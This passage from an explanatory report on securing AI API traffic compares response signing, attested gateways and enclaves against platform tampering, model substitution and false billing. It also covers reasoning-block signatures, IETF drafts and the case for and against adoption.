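| Model substitution by the platform | Detected if the substitute has a different key | Detected if the signed request includes the model name | Prevented where the request body names the model | Limited to models in the contract |
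| False billing | Not covered | Provider's token count signed, but not the charge | Not covered | Detectable from the signed charge |
| Leaks at the provider | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Refusal of service | Visible but not prevented | Visible but not prevented | Visible but not prevented | Visible but not prevented |

None of the four designs would have protected prompts from the break-ins that Dragos found at hosting companies, because each delivers readable text to the host. Protecting prompts at the host requires running the model itself in an enclave. Apple does this for its own AI features, and Xie and colleagues list Tinfoil and Privatemode as other such services. Clients of these services check the whole system before sending a prompt, but they can use only the models that the service hosts.

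The evidence for the designs in the table is uneven. Luo and colleagues tested their own system by attacking it, as did Xie and colleagues, but no outside team has published a test of either system. Neither group measured how often real users would make setup mistakes.

### What providers and platforms offer in December 2026

The most recent evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who wrote in November 2026 that the ordinary relay APIs they tested supported neither provider signatures nor attested forwarding. Some smaller companies sell access through attested gateways, but the mainstream route from an agent to a model still has no end-to-end check.

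#### The signature on reasoning blocks

Anthropic's API returns a field called "signature" in the block containing the model's reasoning, but this is not a signature on the response. Anthropic describes it as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the client sends back unchanged on the next turn. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the API then uses the field to verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

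Only the provider can verify the signature on a reasoning block, because the client has no key. The provider checks it when the client sends the block back. A platform can therefore leave the reasoning block intact and change the tool call beside it.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green examined these blocks from Anthropic and OpenAI. He concluded that Anthropic's field probably contains no digital signature, only encrypted data that the provider can check for changes. Altering the data caused an error, but the API accepted an intact block copied into a different conversation, even under another customer's account.

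Anthropic has since restricted this. It says that on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only the account that created the reasoning can have the model read it again. The same rule applies to several other recent models for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. A platform that spreads one conversation across several Anthropic accounts may therefore lose the model's earlier reasoning. The rule is aimed at people who use Claude's output to train competing models, and it gives the client no new way to check a response.

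#### Standards work

Several people have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so a submission doesn't mean the IETF supports the idea.

*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes the scheme closest to DKIM. The provider signs each response together with the model's name and the time. A public register lists the provider's keys and the addresses allowed to serve its models. The provider also declares whether it signs every response, so a client can tell when a signature is missing. A successor draft from the same month, *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, cites routers that secretly use a cheaper model as one reason for the proposal.

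The original draft signs the exact bytes of the response, so an honest platform would break the signature by reordering two fields. Sign-c's canonical form avoids this problem.

Other drafts address related parts of the problem. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) would link each signed output to a model version, its training data and its deployment settings. *AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) proposes signed receipts for model responses, without requiring an enclave. *HTTP Signature Keys* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) defines web headers to use with HTTP Message Signatures, an existing general standard for signing web traffic.

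A provider can sign requests and responses without waiting for a standard. The open-source library *llm sign* lets a provider with an OpenAI-compatible API do this with its existing TLS certificate. The example in the library's documentation takes only a few lines of code.

### Reasons for and against adoption

A provider needs only one key pair and one signature per response to use sign-c. The first provider to adopt it protects its own customers even if no other provider joins. Signing could also protect the provider's reputation, since a signature would help show that a platform had altered an answer that users blamed on the model.

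But signatures add little for the provider's direct customers, because TLS already protects their connection. Signatures would also help unauthorised resellers prove that they supply the real model, which a provider that bans reselling may not want. If anyone can check the signatures, they could also embarrass the provider by serving as lasting proof that its model wrote something harmful. DKIM signatures have similarly helped outsiders confirm that leaked emails were genuine.

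A routing platform can adopt an enclave without waiting for providers. An honest operator could then show customers evidence that a dishonest one couldn't copy, and companies could make this a condition of purchase. The enclave would also reduce the damage from a break-in, because an intruder in the operator's software outside the enclave couldn't read the conversations.

The operator would have to give up some features or move them into the enclave, which would give users more code to review. A platform that can't read messages can't compress long prompts, reuse answers to similar questions or screen requests for illegal material. AEGIS doesn't convert between formats either, so a developer can't use one format for every model. An organisation that uses its gateway to remove passwords from prompts would have to remove them on each user's machine, before encryption.

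Users also need software that runs the checks and stops when one fails. An expired key or an unrecognised update would then interrupt an agent mid-task, and a developer with a deadline might turn the checks off. Building the checks into popular agents would spare users the setup, but agents can't require signatures until providers start sending them.
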